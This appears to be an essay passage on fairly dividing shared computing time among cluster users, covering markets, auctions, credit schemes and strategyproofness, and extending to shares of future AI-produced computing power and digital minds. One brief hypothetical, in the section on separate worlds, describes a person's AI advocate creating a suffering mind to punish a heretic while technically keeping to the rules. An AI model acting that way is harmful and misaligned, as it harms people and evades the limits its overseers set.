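A task that needs 1 processor and 4 GB gets no benefit from a second processor, but people can often use more of one thing to make up for less of another. Suppose the cluster's 100 hours consist of 50 day hours and 50 night hours. Ada values a day hour at 3 and a night hour at 1, because she likes to watch her simulations run. Ben values a day hour at 1 and a night hour at 3. An equal split gives each of them 25 hours of each kind, which is worth 25 × 3 + 25 × 1 = 100. If Ada trades all her night hours for Ben's day hours, each has 50 hours worth 3 apiece, or 150 per person.

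They could also reach this result through a market with equal budgets. The group gives each of them 100 tokens, which have no other use, and charges 2 tokens for any hour. Ada buys all the day hours and Ben buys all the night hours, so no hours are left over. If both had preferred the day, the price of day hours would have had to rise, and the price of night hours fall, until they bought all the hours of both kinds. Each needs to know only the prices and their own preferences.

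The result is *envy-free*, meaning that nobody would rather have another person's share than their own. Ada, for example, values her own share at 150 and Ben's at 50. Equal budgets guarantee envy-freeness because Ada could have bought anything that Ben bought. They also ensure that her share is worth at least as much to her as the equal split, because she could have bought 25 hours of each kind for exactly 100 tokens.

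Envy-freeness doesn't require a common scale for comparing people's preferences, since Ada judges both her share and Ben's by her own preferences. But it is a weak test on its own, because even switching off the cluster passes it, as nobody then has anything to envy. It also ignores how much each person needs the computing time. If all 100 hours are alike, an even split is envy-free whether Ben's speech recogniser helps deaf patients or only entertains him.

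The same kind of market can divide the 9 processors and 18 GB. *CS 744*, a set of university lecture slides, finds the outcome by maximising the product of the two users' tasks, as the Nash rule does. The market uses all of the memory, but it shares tasks less evenly than dominant resource fairness and gives Ben a reason to lie:

| Procedure | Ada's tasks | Ben's tasks | Memory that tasks actually use |
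|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant resource fairness | 3 | 2 | 14 GB |
| Equal budgets, honest reports | 4.1 | 1.6 | 18 GB |
| Equal budgets, Ben claims to need 2 GB a task | 3.6 | 1.8 | 16.2 GB |

In the last row, Ben says that each of his tasks needs 2 GB when it needs only 1. His claim makes memory seem scarcer and raises its price. Ada needs far more memory than he does, so she can afford fewer tasks, which leaves more processors for him. The same lie gains him nothing under dominant resource fairness, because processors are still the resource he uses most.

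### Why misreporting is hard to prevent

Ada can manipulate the market in day and night hours as well. Suppose the scheduler calculates prices from what people report, and Ada claims a night hour is worth twice as much to her as a day hour. If Ben reports honestly, the prices are about 2.67 tokens for a night hour and 1.33 for a day hour. Ada buys all 50 day hours for about 67 tokens and spends the other 33 on 12.5 night hours. By her real preferences, these hours are worth 162.5 instead of 150. Ben is left with 37.5 night hours, worth 112.5 to him. To do this safely, Ada needs to know roughly what Ben's preferences are, and in a market with thousands of users her report would hardly change the prices.

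People game real schedulers. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a cloud provider that set separate quotas for two stages of data processing, called "map" and "reduce". Some users noticed that the map quota was low, so they ran their map work in the reduce slots. A search company gave dedicated machines to teams that could keep them busy, for instance 80% of the time, so users ran loops that did nothing except keep the processors busy.

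Voting on shared questions has a similar problem. Suppose the ten must choose one of three buildings for the cluster, and the building with the most votes wins. Four people prefer the north building, three the south and three the east. If everyone votes honestly, the north building wins. But if the three who prefer the east building like the north one least, they can vote for the south and make it win by six votes to four.

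The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which *Aggregation* presents alongside Arrow's, shows that this extends beyond counting first choices. Suppose a rule picks a single winner from at least three options without using chance, people may rank the options in any order, and each option can win under some set of rankings. Then someone can sometimes gain by lying, unless the rule always picks the same person's first choice.

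The theorem no longer applies when people can hold only certain preferences. The preferences about backup hours, for example, are single-peaked, with ideals of 5 for Ada, 10 for Ben and 30 for Carla. If the group takes the middle report, the answer is 10. Carla can't raise it by reporting 100, and reporting less than 10 would lower it, making her worse off. If the group took the average instead, honest reports would give 15, and Carla could raise the answer to her ideal of 30 by reporting 75.

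People dividing private shares also have limited preferences, because each of them wants more. Zhou (1990), in *Inefficiency of Strategy-Proof Allocation Mechanisms in Pure Exchange Economies*, proved that this limit isn't enough to make honesty safe when two people divide two or more kinds of goods. If people can have any of the tastes economists usually allow, a procedure that is both efficient and strategyproof must always give everything to the same person. The result holds even if people's values add up from hour to hour, as Ada's and Ben's do.

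Ada and Ben therefore have to give something up when they divide day and night hours. An equal split is strategyproof but misses the gains from trade, while the market is efficient but lets Ada gain by lying. Dominant resource fairness avoids Zhou's result only because its users need resources in fixed proportions. If Ada could rewrite her code to use more memory and fewer processors, the rule might no longer find an efficient division.

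With more people, there are other exceptions, though none is attractive. For example, Carla could always get nothing, while her report decides whether Ada or Ben gets the whole cluster. Nobody gains by lying, because Carla gets nothing whatever she reports and the other two have no influence. Zhou conjectured that with three or more people, every efficient and strategyproof procedure has someone who always gets nothing. *Toward general impossibility theorems in pure exchange economies* gave counterexamples with four or more people, but left open whether any efficient and strategyproof procedure can avoid giving everything to one person each time.

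### Paying with money

Charging users for resources can make it safe for them to report their preferences honestly. Suppose Ada values an extra slot on the cluster at 30 dollars and Ben values it at 20. In a *second-price auction*, each submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder gets the slot but pays the second-highest bid. If both bid honestly, Ada gets the slot and pays 20 dollars.

Ada can't do better by bidding anything else. If she bids 25, she still pays 20. If she bids 15, she loses a slot she would have been willing to buy for 20. Ben could win by bidding 31, but he would then pay 30 for something worth 20 to him. A person's bid affects whether they win but not what they pay if they do, so their best bid is their true value. Ada pays 20 because that is what the slot is worth to Ben, who goes without it when she wins.

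The auction avoids the impossibility results by adding money. It assumes that each dollar is worth the same to Ada however many slots she has, and likewise for Ben. The payment must also go to someone other than Ada and Ben. If they split it equally, Ben gets 10 dollars when both bid honestly, but he could get 14.50 by bidding 29, which would raise Ada's payment to 29.

The main objection to an auction is that it favours the rich. Ada may offer 30 dollars because she needs the slot more, or because she has more money. If a dollar matters three times as much to Ben as to Ada, his bid of 20 dollars is twice the sacrifice of hers, and the auction gives the slot to the person who wants it less. An economist who refuses to compare people's utilities can't recognise this as a mistake, but the ten users would notice if the same wealthy colleague won every slot.

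Giving every user an equal budget of tokens would remove the advantage of wealth. But honest bidding was safe in the second-price auction on the assumption that money has a value outside the auction, and this isn't true of tokens. Ada can use them only to buy slots, so she has to guess what those slots will cost before she knows how much a token is worth to her.

### Auctions for food

Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to about 210 regional food banks in the United States, has faced both problems on a large scale. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes the charity's former queue, in which the next truckload went to the food bank that had received the least relative to the number of poor people in its area. Food banks received nearly equal pounds of food per client, but the charity treated every pound alike and didn't know what the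 food banks already had, since they got about three quarters of their food elsewhere. It once offered potatoes to an Idaho food bank that already had a warehouse full of them.

Selling the food for money would have shown which food banks wanted what. But Feeding America feared that the amount of food each one got would then depend on its skill at raising funds and the wealth of its area. In 2005, the charity introduced a currency of "shares" that food banks could spend only on food. Each food bank's budget depends on need. Food banks submit sealed bids for truckloads twice every weekday, and each night the charity redistributes the spent shares, again according to need.

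Other rules help smaller food banks. They can borrow shares without interest when they have too few to win a popular load, and two of them can bid together and split a truckload. Bidders can also make negative bids, which let them gain shares by taking food that nobody wants.

Prendergast, an economist who helped design the auction, argued for charging winners the second-highest bid. The group decided that winners should pay what they bid, because everyone could understand that. Under this rule, a food bank can save shares by bidding less than a load is worth to it, so it has to guess what others will bid.

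The prices revealed large differences in value that the queue had hidden. One pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Food banks with plenty of food from other donors bought small amounts of expensive items and left some shares unspent, which lowered prices for the others. Food banks with less bought more of the cheap food, and ended up with 66% more of it and 10% more of the expensive food than under the old system.

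Altmann, an economist at Oxford, used the bids to estimate what each food bank needed at different times. He found that the change raised welfare as much as a 17.1% increase in the quantity of food would have. *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2016) reports that the supply of food rose by roughly 100 million pounds around the time of the change. Food that the food banks themselves put up for sale contributed only about 12 million pounds a year, and the rest of the increase could have had causes other than the auction.

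Food banks still bid in the auction twice a day, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025). KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025) describes a Missouri food bank that won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares.

Prendergast gives two reasons why a special currency suited the food banks. Over a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a food bank that saves its shares will soon find something else to buy. The food banks also expect to keep taking part for years. The cluster meets both conditions because it offers 100 new hours every day to the same ten people. A visiting student with one deadline would have much less reason to save tokens.

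### An auction inside Google

Google tried something similar for computing. Stokely, Winget and colleagues (2009), in *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters*, explain that operators usually set each team's quota by hand. This works for small systems, but in a large one the operator can't know how much it would cost each team to move its work to another cluster, or to use more memory and less disk space.

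Google gave its engineering teams budget dollars to buy, sell and trade processors, memory and disk space in particular clusters. A team could list several bundles that would suit it equally well, such as the same resources in either of two clusters, and state the most it would pay. The auction then worked in steps:

1. It started each resource at a minimum price, which was higher in crowded clusters.
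2. At the current prices, a program selected the cheapest acceptable bundle for each team, or nothing if every bundle exceeded the team's limit.
3. Wherever demand was greater than supply, the price rose, and the program repeated the second step.
4. When no resource was in excess demand, the auction ended, and all buyers of a resource paid the same price per unit.

Stokely and colleagues rejected the standard extension of the second-price auction to bundles because it would have taken too long to compute and doesn't produce a single price for each resource that teams can use to plan. Their method took a few minutes for about 100 bidders and 100 resources. It finds prices at which supply covers demand but doesn't search for the best allocation, and it may never finish if some teams are buying and selling at once.

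Google ran six experimental auctions over several months. Most bids were for resources in underused clusters, and most offers to sell came from overused ones, as the starting prices encouraged. Some large teams sold expensive capacity and moved. Others paid high premiums to stay in crowded clusters because moving would have cost them more. No central operator had to judge which teams could move cheaply.

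Teams also became better at guessing prices. Over the last three auctions, the typical gap between a winning bid and the final price fell from 0.92% to 0.09%. Some teams learned to profit from price differences between one auction and the next, and Google redesigned its budgeting to discourage hoarding. Google's own staff reported these early results, with no comparison group. The paper also leaves out how Google decided each team's starting budget, which largely determines how much a team can buy.

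### Credits for people who wait

Deciding what to bid in an auction takes effort. Computer scientists have developed a simpler currency for users whose needs vary. Suppose Ada can use all 100 hours on Monday and Ben can use none. On Tuesday, each can use all 100. Max-min fairness gives Ada 100 hours on Monday and splits Tuesday equally, so over the two days she gets 150 hours and he gets 50. Each day's division looks fair on its own, but Ben gets nothing in return for the hours he gave up on Monday.

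*Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023) proposes keeping a record of such favours. Users lose credits when they borrow capacity beyond a guaranteed amount, and earn credits when others borrow capacity they have donated. When demand exceeds supply, the scheduler serves whoever has the most credits. If nobody has a guaranteed amount, Ben gets the whole cluster on Tuesday, and both end up with 100 hours. If the group guarantees everyone 25 hours a day, Ada gets 25 on Tuesday and Ben gets 75. A larger guarantee protects users from getting very little on any one day but makes it harder to even out their totals later.

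In the paper's example, three users with the same average demand share 6 units of capacity over five rounds. Under max-min fairness, one user gets 10 units in total and another gets 5, because it needs most of its capacity in rounds when the others are also busy. With credits, each user gets 8 units.

Vuppalapati and colleagues then tested Karma with the memory demands of 100 customers of Snowflake, a cloud database company, over 15 minutes. Under max-min fairness, the best-off user received four times as much memory as the worst-off. Karma reduced this ratio to 1.5. Both methods used about 95% of the memory, so Karma made the division fairer without leaving more memory idle.

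The scheme is nearly strategyproof. Users can't increase the total capacity they can use by overstating their needs, because the extra capacity uses up credits and lowers their priority later. They can sometimes gain by understating their needs, which saves credits for a busier time, but only if they know what everyone else will need in future. At best, this raises a user's total by half. With ten users, a wrong guess could cut it to a sixth. The proofs assume there is no guaranteed amount.

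These assurances hold because Karma treats every hour that a user needs as equally valuable. If Ada has a thesis deadline on Friday and only routine work on Monday, the scheduler spends her credits in the same way on both days. She could save credits by hiding Monday's work, but such misreporting can backfire. If the scheduler let her report how much she valued each day, Monday and Friday hours would become different goods, and Zhou's problem would return.

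Other schemes let people choose when to spend credits. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Nax and colleagues, 2024) tested a separate system, also called Karma, in which people pass credits to each other but can't sell them for money. In an experiment with human participants, the system produced lasting gains in welfare, which suggests that ordinary users can manage such a currency.

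### Sharing processors for AI

Clusters that train AI models can use the same procedures. Kube-Batch's *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)* describes a scheduler that counts graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training, as a resource, along with ordinary processors and memory. It calculates each job's largest share of any resource and gives the next turn to the job whose largest share is smallest. If Ada's training job holds half of the graphics processors, its largest share is at least half, even if it uses very little memory.

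AI companies have published little about how they divide such chips between their own teams. Rickard (2023), in *The Truth About GPU Utilization*, quotes the programmer John Carmack's resignation letter from Meta, which objected to seeing graphics processors only 5% in use. Rickard thinks most computing resources in most organisations are less than half used, though he makes an exception for training jobs and gives no measurements.

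Waste on that scale would make the choice between max-min fairness and an equal-budget market much less important than getting teams to lend idle chips. Teams have a reason not to lend, because new chips take a long time to arrive and lent ones may not be returned when needed. Credits would give lenders a claim to extra capacity later. But managers would still have to decide how much capacity each team starts with, and a team with a small budget can't save enough for a large training run if everyone else's credits grow faster.

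## Giving each person a private share of future computing power

The ten users could rely almost entirely on equal starting budgets to divide the computing time. Each user would permanently get 10 hours a day, to use as they like or trade when a trade helps both sides. Most of what Ada and Ben want concerns their own hours, so the group would rarely need to decide whether her protein work matters more than his speech recogniser.

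Some people who think about very advanced AI would divide the whole future into private shares. They imagine a system powerful enough to turn matter and energy across much of the universe into computing power, which could run human minds as well as simulations. Leake proposes that everyone alive now should start with a roughly equal share of this computing power and choose how to use it, whether to continue their own life, create new people, or do anything else.

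TechSpot reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has wondered about a more modest version, in which "universal basic compute" might replace universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of a future model's computing power to use, resell or donate to something like cancer research. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* includes the goal of giving everyone on Earth a personal AGI, an AI system with broad human-level abilities. That alone would not settle how to divide shared resources, since ten people who each have a loyal assistant would still have to share 100 hours.

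### Who starts with how much

If nobody plans how to divide future resources, they will probably go to whoever owns the AI systems that produce them. People who expect this have a reason to seize control of AI instead of spending money on making it safe, and giving everyone an equal share removes that reason.

One objection is that people who did more to bring about a good future should get more of it. Investors and researchers may also need the prospect of a reward before they will do the work. But a large reward can encourage recklessness. Suppose a developer can build a powerful system himself, with a 10% chance that it is safe and a 90% chance that it kills everyone. If he stands aside, a better team has a 15% chance of success. Everyone who survives gets one ordinary share, except that a successful builder gets *r* shares. If he cares only about his own share, he compares:

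0.10 × *r* with 0.15 × 1

He goes ahead whenever *r* is above 1.5, even though this makes everyone's death more likely. Taking shares away from reckless people afterwards doesn't help much, because if a gamble succeeds, the person who took it seems to have saved everyone, and if it fails, nobody is left to punish him. The group could cap the reward or base it on the risks a developer should have foreseen, but a low cap gives people little reason to make large sacrifices.

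It also matters who holds the shares. If each country received a share in proportion to its population, a dictator could control the lives of everyone who ever lived in his country's part of space. Giving each citizen an equal share would prevent this only if the citizens themselves decided how to use their shares.

Equal shares may not stay equal. If Ben and Carla each start with 10 hours of computing time, and Ben's share passes to one heir in each generation while Carla and her descendants each divide theirs among three children, then after two generations Ben's heir has 10 hours and each of Carla's nine grandchildren has about 1.1. Shares can also become unequal when people sell them. Someone who sells a permanent share has nothing left, whereas someone who sells only this month's computing time gets more next month.

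A defender can answer that unequal results are acceptable when they come from people's own choices, but Carla's grandchildren did not choose the size of their family or the date of the division. It is hard to see why the people alive on one particular day should divide everything that anyone will ever use.

### When Ada creates nine people

New people are a more urgent problem if they can live as software, because Ada could create them in an afternoon. Suppose each of the ten has 10 hours and she creates nine new people. The group could divide the hours again among all nineteen, or make the newcomers live on what Ada gives them.

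| | Hours for each newcomer | Hours for Ada's group | Hours for Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Ada creates anyone | – | 10 | 10 |
| All nineteen share equally | about 5.3 | about 53 | about 5.3 |
| Newcomers share Ada's hours | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| All ten founders create nine people each, and everyone shares equally | 1 | 10 | 1 |

The best argument for sharing equally is that the newcomers are people too. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively propose that two beings with the same abilities and conscious experiences have the same moral status, however they came to exist. A newcomer with 1 hour can fairly ask why Carla should have 10 just because she was there first. If Carla didn't know whether she would arrive early or late, she would be unlikely to choose a rule that gave the early arrivals everything. Some people reject this reasoning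 because they know they are early, and say that anyone who wants to help later people can do so out of their own share.

But sharing equally rewards Ada for creating people. Her group's hours rise from 10 to about 53, and her colleagues lose almost half of theirs. If each colleague responds by creating nine people, the cluster has 100 users with 1 hour apiece. Every founder's group is then back to 10 hours, but each founder has personally lost 90% of their hours.

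Bostrom and Shulman see the same danger for elections and welfare payments. If someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. A universal basic income would also need limits on reproduction much sooner than it would in a human society, where families grow slowly. Bostrom and Shulman think equal moral status is compatible with some unequal treatment, so copies made illegally to win an election might get less political power than other minds.

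If newcomers' shares come out of Ada's, she gives up her own hours to create them, and her colleagues don't need to approve her decision. But the rule lets her make the newcomers very poor. If she creates 999 people and shares her hours with them equally, each of them gets 36 seconds a day. She might even design them to be happy with this. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent doesn't reliably protect minds designed to consent, and they advise against creating minds that will probably suffer, even if those minds would be glad to exist.

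The group could therefore let Ada create people only if she gives each of them enough for a decent life. If that takes 2 hours a day, she can create four people and keep 2 hours for herself. This seems better than either simple rule, because it protects Carla's hours without letting Ada create paupers. But each newcomer still gets only a fifth of Carla's share, and the ten have to agree on what a decent life requires.

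A tax on everyone's hours could reduce the remaining inequality. Many people would probably prefer a society that taxes permanent fortunes and gives some of the proceeds to the young. Suppose the nine newcomers start out sharing Ada's hours, and every year the scheduler redistributes a tenth of everyone's hours equally among all nineteen people. Ada and the newcomers together have about 32 hours after seven years, and their total approaches 53. In the long run, the tax therefore gives Ada the same reward for creating people as immediate equal sharing does, unless the group also limits how many she can create.

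Leake avoids part of the problem by ruling out children. In comments on *everything is okay*, a short story set in Leake's own utopia, Leake allows only copies of existing people, saying that children are too hard to work out. Some people would accept no substitute for a family and would have to go without one. Others might accept a substitute, such as merging copies of two people's minds into one that agrees beforehand to become childlike. Leake leaves open whether a well-designed AI system could find a way to allow real children.

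Copies need computing power too. If nine copies of Ada count as nine new people, the calculation is the same as before. If they count as one person, they and Ada have to share her 10 hours, and she gains nothing by copying herself. Treating them as one person is easier to defend on the day she makes them, when they all want the same things, than a century later, when they may have become very different people.

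### Counting chickens

*In the Name of All That Needs Saving* proposes a patchwork of private regions whose sizes depend on how much each being has at stake, instead of being equal for everyone. It considers nonhuman beings as well as people.

Its main example involves Alice and Bob, who love each other, and two chickens. Alice and Bob would each keep 40% of any share they received, give 40% to the other, spend 10% on their house, and give 10% to the chickens. The chickens would keep all of theirs. Alice thinks a person's claim should count ten times as much as a chicken's, while Bob would count all four claims equally.

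| | Alice's final share | Bob's final share | Each chicken's final share | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person counts as ten chickens | about 36% | about 36% | about 9% | about 9% |
| All four count equally | 20% | 20% | 27.5% | 5% |

When all four count equally, the chickens end up with more than the people because they give nothing away. If Bob were a dictator who followed only his own wishes, he would give Alice 40%, twice what she would get under his idea of fairness.

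That may not be a good objection to Bob's rule. Alice and Bob chose to give some of their shares to the chickens and the house, so they can't complain that these gifts left them with less. Their real disagreement is over whether each chicken should start with a quarter of everything, and someone has to settle that before there are any private shares. Neither a vote nor a market can settle it neutrally, because someone must first decide whether the chickens take part.

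### Separate worlds and their borders

*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) would give each person a separate utopia. Each person's AI advocate would work out what that person would want on reflection and then build it. People could pool their resources to live together, and a few basic rules would apply everywhere, such as bans on unwanted torture and on using one's world as a weapon. Roko expects distance to prevent most other conflicts, since people mostly fight with those near them.

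Cederborg objected that distance protects people less when someone else's advocate is a very clever AI system trying to punish them. Suppose Bob's religion requires his advocate to punish heretics, and Steve is one. The advocate can't act on Steve directly, but it might create a mind that Steve could have become, designed to agree to exist and then suffer without anyone torturing it. If Steve regards this mind as himself, the advocate has hurt him without breaking the rules. Someone could forbid this trick, but a clever advocate would look for another. As in bargaining, Cederborg's remedy is to limit which wishes about Steve an advocate can adopt.

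Roko suggested a "cosmic block" that would keep Bob and his advocate from knowing that Steve exists. The block would have to remove a great deal from Bob's memory, including every conversation he ever had about Steve. Blocking a famous person would be even harder. The advocate would then have to work out what Bob wants from a damaged record of his life.

Another of Roko's suggestions lets people give up some of their own computing time to block a use of someone else's that they can't accept. If Ada wants to run a simulation that uses 3 hours, Ben can prevent it by giving up 3 of his own, and the system destroys all 6. Both lose, so they have a reason to negotiate instead. But someone who needs little computing time can give up a lot of it to destroy other people's. As Cederborg pointed out, a narrow majority could use this rule to destroy all of a minority's resources. On the cluster, six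 people could give up 40 of their 60 hours to leave the other four with nothing, and still have 20 hours among themselves. Roko would ban threats to do this, but the six might do it without making a threat, because they prefer a world without the other four.

### Trading nearby resources for distant ones

Giving everyone an equal share of every resource may also be wasteful, because people care about different parts of the universe. Many people mainly want a good life on or near Earth. Others want as much happiness as possible to exist anywhere, so they care far more about distant galaxies, where nearly all the resources are. This second group would benefit from trading its claims near Earth for claims elsewhere.

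Suppose each group gets 100 units of utility from having all the resources it cares about most, and 1 unit from having all the others. Splitting everything evenly gives each group 50 + 0.5 = 50.5. If the first group takes everything near Earth and the second takes the distant galaxies, each gets 100. Ada and Ben gained in the same way by trading day hours for night hours, but on a far smaller scale.

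One detailed plan arranges the universe in layers around Earth. The innermost layer is a familiar world without factory farms or extreme poverty. Further out, people live for centuries, change their bodies, or live inside simulations. The outermost layers contain whatever is best according to the most demanding moral theories, which might be vast numbers of simple minds in constant bliss, or something no human today would recognise as valuable. Barriers would stop people in the inner layers from learning about the outer ones. By most measures, this would make their lives worse than they could have been, so the plan includes moving people outward when they die, if they would agree to it on reflection.

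The plan's advocate gives it only about a 5% chance of happening. The figure is the product of rough guesses for four conditions: resources go to the people who value them most (75%), both kinds of values have similar influence when the division takes place (50%), people with different kinds of values continue to want different resources (45%), and the division lasts (30%).

The third condition is doubtful because unusual tastes don't always go with a preference for distant resources. Someone who wants a mechanical body might also want to live next to historic Earth, while someone with ordinary tastes might want billions of happy descendants and need other galaxies to house them. If both groups want the distant galaxies, they have much less to trade. The conflict near Earth may be easier to resolve if people can copy themselves. Each person could live a traditional human life here while their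 copies do as they please elsewhere, so keeping Earth traditional would restrict only a tiny part of anyone's existence.

### A floor or a ceiling

Defenders of private worlds often propose them only as a minimum standard. They say that a reasonable way of combining people's preferences should do at least as well as giving each person a private world, as isolated as that person wants, and letting groups merge theirs if they choose. This outcome would be far better than extinction, and nearly everyone could accept it without starting a war to get something better.

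Someone who cares about the total value in the universe may find this floor very low. Suppose a universe without people is worth 1, a future of private worlds is worth 1,000, and the best possible future is worth 1,000,000. The future of private worlds is a thousand times better than extinction, but it falls 99.9% short of the best possible future, so this person would be almost as disappointed by it as by extinction.

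The defenders reply that very few people care about the total in this way. To most people, a future in which they and their families live well is not nearly as bad as extinction, and a future in which they were dismantled to build happier minds would be terrible. If most people were utilitarians, private shares would produce a mostly utilitarian universe anyway.

Trade could also help the utilitarians a great deal even if they are few. Suppose they are 1% of the population, start with 1% of everything, and value resources as in the earlier example. To the other 99%, the utilitarians' share of nearby resources is worth 1 unit, while all the majority's own distant galaxies are worth only 0.99. The majority would therefore gain slightly by trading all their distant galaxies for that share. They could hold out for better terms, but both sides could still benefit from a deal that gives the utilitarians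 almost everything they want. The floor looks very low only if such trades fail, for example because other people also want the distant galaxies or want to control what happens there.

Private shares don't help someone who is still unsure what is valuable and wants the future to be good by whatever standards they would reach after long thought. Other people's private worlds may never allow such thought. Owners could change their minds later, but they could also ask their AI systems to remove their moral doubts. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for* argues that society should stay able to steer towards a good future rather than aim for one narrow ideal. Dividing the universe permanently in the next few decades would make this harder, because owners could later change how they use their own shares but not the division itself.

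Private worlds may also be bad for the people who live in them but don't own them. People compete for status in much of ordinary life, and not everyone can come first. An owner who wants to be admired above everyone else could create people to rank below them. Defenders concede that some private worlds would be bad in this way but still prefer them to extinction. The arrangement poses little risk to owners, but the people they create may have no share of computing power and no way to leave.

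Owners who treat everyone well may still neglect things that almost all of them want. But Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that spreading power widely increases what people can gain by pooling resources for such things.

### Worlds that others cannot bear

If Carla can't accept that torture happens anywhere, a private world without torture doesn't give her what she wants. A private share also doesn't satisfy someone who can't stand the thought of strangers having gay sex in a distant galaxy. The proposal treats these two preferences alike unless the group adds a rule to distinguish them. Defenders of private shares often say they would rather put up with things they dislike far away than let other people control their lives.

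A more careful procedure has people bargain twice. In the first round, each person's utility function ignores how other people's lives go. Let *u*(*x*, *z*, *y*) be Ben's utility, where *x* is everything he experiences, *z* is everything other people experience, and *y* is everything that nobody experiences. The first round replaces it with:

*v*(*x*, *y*) = the highest value that *u*(*x*, *z*, *y*) takes for any *z*

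The calculation treats other people's lives as if they already went exactly as Ben would like. He can't get a better deal by wanting Ada punished, because the calculation assumes that this wish has already come true. The first round therefore mainly settles what each person gets for their own life. If they fail to agree, they get whatever would happen without the AI system, which might be extinction.

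The second round uses everyone's full preferences, including those about other people, and the outcome of the first round becomes the new disagreement point. Suppose Ben would give up 10 units of utility to end a simulation in Ada's world, and stopping it would lose her only 2. Ada would also give up 10 units to end something in Ben's world that is worth only 2 to him. If both stop, each gains a net 8 units. But Ada can refuse if her simulation matters more to her than anything Ben offers, and Ben then has to accept it.

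The first round doesn't remove every hostile wish. Suppose Ben wants to experience Ada's suffering by running a perfect copy of her inside his own mind. Her suffering is then part of *x*, his own experience, so the calculation leaves it in. The group could forbid anyone to copy an existing person without that person's consent. This would protect Ada, but not a new person Ben creates to resemble her.

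Carla has the opposite problem. In the first round, her concern for people who suffer in other worlds has no effect. In the second, she can help them only if the owners of those worlds agree, and an owner who enjoys cruelty may demand most of her share in return. A universal ban on torture would work better for her, but the group would have to decide on it together instead of leaving the choice to each owner.

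Some conflicts concern a single place that two people can't divide. One person may think that wild nature is full of horrible suffering and want AI systems to look after every animal on Earth. Another may think that a planet managed by AI would be a kind of torture for everything living on it. An advocate of private shares can reply that people who worry most about suffering usually care about the whole universe, so they might give up their claim to Earth in return for less suffering in many other places. That trade would satisfy someone who wants as little total suffering as possible, but not someone who cares about Earth's animals in particular.

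## Using shared goals to settle competing claims

When Ada and Ben both want all 100 hours and have nothing else to trade, they can't reach agreement from their local preferences alone. But each also has views about how to run a cluster, and those views may be much closer than their claims. A group can use these global preferences by asking people to judge a dispute as if it were someone else's, having them agree on a rule before they know what they will need, or letting them pool resources for something they all want.

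### Judging the dispute as if it were someone else's

Ada and Ben each want all 100 hours, so their preferred splits are 100 hours apart. Suppose Dev asks each of them how two strangers should divide the hours if one needs them for protein simulations and the other for a speech recogniser. Ada thinks medical research should come first and gives 75 hours to the simulations and 25 to the recogniser. Ben gives 50 to each. Their answers are only 25 hours apart, and the midpoint, 62.5 hours for the simulations and 37.5 for the recogniser, is 12.5 hours from what each of them considers fair.

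Dev's question does the reverse of a filter on external preferences, which keeps what people want for themselves and discards what they want for others. The question also gives Ada a reason to lie, because if she knows that Dev will use the midpoint, she can answer 100/0 and get 75 hours. Asking all ten people makes lying less useful. Every division between two people is a point on a line, so the group can sort the ten answers and take the fifth, much as it took the middle report about backups. If Ada's honest answer is above the fifth, raising it to 100 does not change the result.

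Honest answers can be biased too. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, describe a 1979 study in which one person had been paid 25 dollars for 7 hours of work, and participants said what another person should get for 10 hours. Participants who were told they had worked the 10 hours thought they should get 35.24 dollars on average. Those told they had worked the 7 hours thought the other person should get 30.29. Equal hourly pay would have been 35.71 dollars and equal total pay 25, so the first group's average was close to equal hourly pay and the second's was about halfway between the two. Both answers are defensible, but people leaned towards the principle that suited them.

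Biases like this can be expensive. Babcock and colleagues gave 49 pairs of business students the same 27 pages about a road accident. In each pair, one student played a plaintiff suing the other for 100,000 dollars. They had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes without a deal cost each side 5,000 dollars in pretend legal fees. If they didn't settle, the defendant had to pay the award a real judge had already chosen. The outcome counted towards their course grades. Before negotiating, each student guessed the judge's award. The plaintiff's guess was on average 6,562 dollars higher than the defendant's in the 39 pairs that settled, and 41,800 dollars higher in the 10 pairs that didn't.

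In 23 of the pairs, both students first listed the weaknesses in their own case. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. Earlier experiments had only told people about the bias. This didn't help, because people expected to find it only in their opponents. Dev should therefore ask Ada to write down the weakest points of her claim before she judges the strangers, instead of warning her to be fair. The participants were students, and the instructions may have hinted at what the experimenters hoped to see. But Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, also found self-serving judgments among Pennsylvania school boards and teachers' unions. According to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, the researchers had asked each side for a fair list of comparable nearby towns.

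In another version of the lawsuit experiment, some students read the file before they knew which side they would take. Only 6% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 28% of pairs who knew their roles from the start. People seem to become biased while reading the evidence, giving more weight to whatever helps their side.

### Agreeing before anyone knows their claim

A group can take advantage of this by choosing a rule while its members are still unsure what they will need. This is the idea behind the veil of ignorance. Harsanyi expected people behind the veil to maximise average utility, while Rawls expected them to protect the worst position, partly because he denied that they would have any basis for judging how likely they were to end up in each position.

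The ignorance can also be real. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that people can agree on general rules more easily than on particular decisions, because they can't foresee which side they will be on in many future disputes. Suppose one of the ten, chosen at random each day, has a deadline that makes an hour worth 3 to that person instead of 1. The group can give everyone 10 hours, or give the person with the deadline 55 hours and everyone else 5.

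| Rule | Value on an ordinary day | Value on a deadline day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 10 | 30 | 12 |
| Priority for deadlines | 5 | 165 | 21 |

All ten would accept the deadline rule in advance. But on any given morning, nine of them would each gain 5 hours by scrapping it, and they could outvote the tenth. So the group has to adopt the rule early and make it hard to repeal.

This argument only persuades people who really are uncertain. If Carla knows that she will never have a deadline, she loses 5 hours a day under the rule and gains nothing. Rawls would have her set that knowledge aside, but she can reasonably ask why she should keep an agreement that she never made and would not make now.

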